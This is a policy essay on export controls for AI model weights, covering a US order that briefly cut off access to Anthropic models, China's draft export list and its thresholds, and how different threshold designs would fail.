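The US government has shown that it can shut down a closed model quickly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

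The order followed a report that a jailbreak in Fable 5 might help hackers. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on sale for months (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It is also unclear whether letting a foreigner use a model that stays on American computers is an export.

No company can switch off a model once its weights are published. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but "only at the right chokepoints". The obvious candidates are the chips that run a model and the companies that host it.

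Controls on chips affect the next model more than the current one. The American rule of November 2026 on renting overseas computing power to Chinese companies applies above the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running K3, about a twelfth of that limit. The rule may slow the training of K3's successors, but it won't stop somebody from renting enough chips to run K3.

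Controls on hosts mostly affect lawful users. Lawfare reports that American officials have discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Either measure would make it harder for an American hospital to rent K3, while an attacker could use a host abroad. In Commey's terms, the measures would lower λ<sub>D</sub> and barely change λ<sub>S</sub>. They make more sense for reducing dependence on Chinese suppliers than for preventing misuse.

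The government could instead require an export licence before anyone publishes the weights. An article in Just Security objects that developers would then have to check who their customers were, which would end open access, and that export controls do little about misuse at home. The article is right about misuse at home, but the loss of open access doesn't count against a rule meant to keep only the most dangerous models closed. A court could also strike down such a rule. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether the American constitution protects weights as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case it does.

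### What Beijing has signalled

An American threshold would do much more if China adopted one as well. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness and control. In his July speech, President Xi called for open source, then turned to keeping AI secure and controllable. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so officials evidently considered the release of K3 an acceptable risk.

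China has good reasons to keep its models open. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights gets developers around the world to improve Chinese models, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to them. Open models also win China influence abroad. One Chinese law professor expects that countries which use Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them.

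China also showed signs of tightening control. By early July the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Later that month, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster explained the idea of tiered limits to ordinary readers.

The ministry's draft export list of October 16 turned part of this into a proposal. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the terms. A company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

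- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The draft was not final as of November 20. It combines two fixed thresholds with a third set relative to the frontier, but barely restricts open release. Technology that is already public is exempt, and a company publishing new weights could get an automatic licence. The ministry said such exports could proceed once the company had registered them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. An interim registration rule is already in force. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open releases within a week, according to the state media account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

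Automatic licences cover only the restricted technologies, so they wouldn't apply to the AI hacking tools that the draft would ban companies from exporting. That ban is the draft's closest thing to a real limit on open release. Akin lists no equivalent AI entry for help with biological weapons, although the biomedical part of the draft would ban exports of techniques for genetically enhancing pathogens. Webster likewise thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could persuade Beijing to restrict open models. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already monitors the internet closely and the best models are expensive to run.

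A limit of 10²⁶ training operations will permit stronger models as training becomes more efficient, while a limit of 2 trillion parameters will cover more models as developers build larger ones. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters so far, including K3. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A developer could avoid the parameter limit by keeping a model just below it.

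The top-ten test is harder to avoid but very vague. It can count usage and training efficiency as well as performance, and the draft doesn't say whose rankings to use. A mediocre model could qualify because it was popular. The ministry plans to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Removing them makes more sense for protecting China's technical lead than for preventing attacks, since an old model can still be dangerous.

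The draft therefore lets Beijing restrict open release later without committing it to do so. Officials could stop issuing automatic licences, and they would already know from registration which companies planned to publish. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of open models but isn't doing so.

### What closure would mean for countries that rely on open models

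If Beijing did stop open releases, much of the harm would be outside China. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Cheung and Wang report that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models. Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to afford to train a frontier model from scratch, so they adapt open ones to local languages and laws. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) expects Indian businesses that use Chinese models to face uncertainty about future releases and commercial use.

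Closure wouldn't take away the models they already have. A ministry that had downloaded K3 could keep running it indefinitely, but it would get no successor. If the frontier continued to rise by 15 points a year, the ministry's model would fall another 30 points behind in two years. This might not matter for translating forms, but it would matter a lot for defending a power grid against attackers with newer models.

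These countries could rent better models instead. China's draft does not restrict access through hosted services, so a foreign hospital could still send questions to a Chinese company's model, but it would have to send patient data abroad and accept that the supplier could cut it off. Relying on American suppliers carries the same risk. At the G7 summit in June, days after the order to Anthropic had abruptly cut off access, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next.

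The effect of restricting open release also depends on which country does it. If only the United States did, foreign users would turn to Chinese models, and attackers could too. If only China did, fewer strong open models would remain, because the leading American companies rarely publish their models' weights. If both did, everyone else would lose access to new weights above the threshold. Other countries would find a shared threshold easier to accept if the two guaranteed them access to hosted models and help with defence, but neither has promised that as part of a release rule.

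### Which design fails first

The answer depends on what changes first.

| What happens | What fails first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training keeps getting cheaper | A compute limit | Developers reach the same ability with fewer operations |
| A strong foreign developer ignores the rule | A fixed threshold in one country | Attackers and customers download the foreign model |
| Every leading country enforces the rule | A fixed threshold, as a way to preserve competition | Open models fall about 15 points further behind each year |
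| A dangerous ability appears that defenders can't counter quickly | A frontier-relative threshold | Open models gain the ability a few months after closed ones |
| Attackers find substitutes faster than defenders install protection | Early access for defenders | The head start is over before it has protected anyone |

Compute limits are the weakest, as K3 shows, and regulators should use them only to decide which models to test.

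For hacking, a fixed threshold in one country would fail almost as soon. If an American regulator set the threshold at the level of today's best closed models, a foreign open model would probably pass it within 4 to 7 months, which is how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. American open developers would then lose customers, while attackers could use the foreign model. A frontier-relative threshold, with enough warning for defenders to install patches, is a better choice while foreign releases continue. It would become too weak if open models became able to break into well-defended networks faster than defenders could respond, and then only a limit that China also enforced would help much.

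For biology, the fixed threshold is justified despite that weakness. Few ordinary customers need a model that can help make a pathogen, so the threshold would reduce competition only slightly, and filtering could keep many models below it. A frontier-relative threshold would work poorly here because delaying a release by a few months gives little protection against a pathogen. One foreign release could still defeat the rule. DeepSeek at least tests for biological risk before it publishes, but China's draft gives the government no clear duty to stop a release because of that risk.
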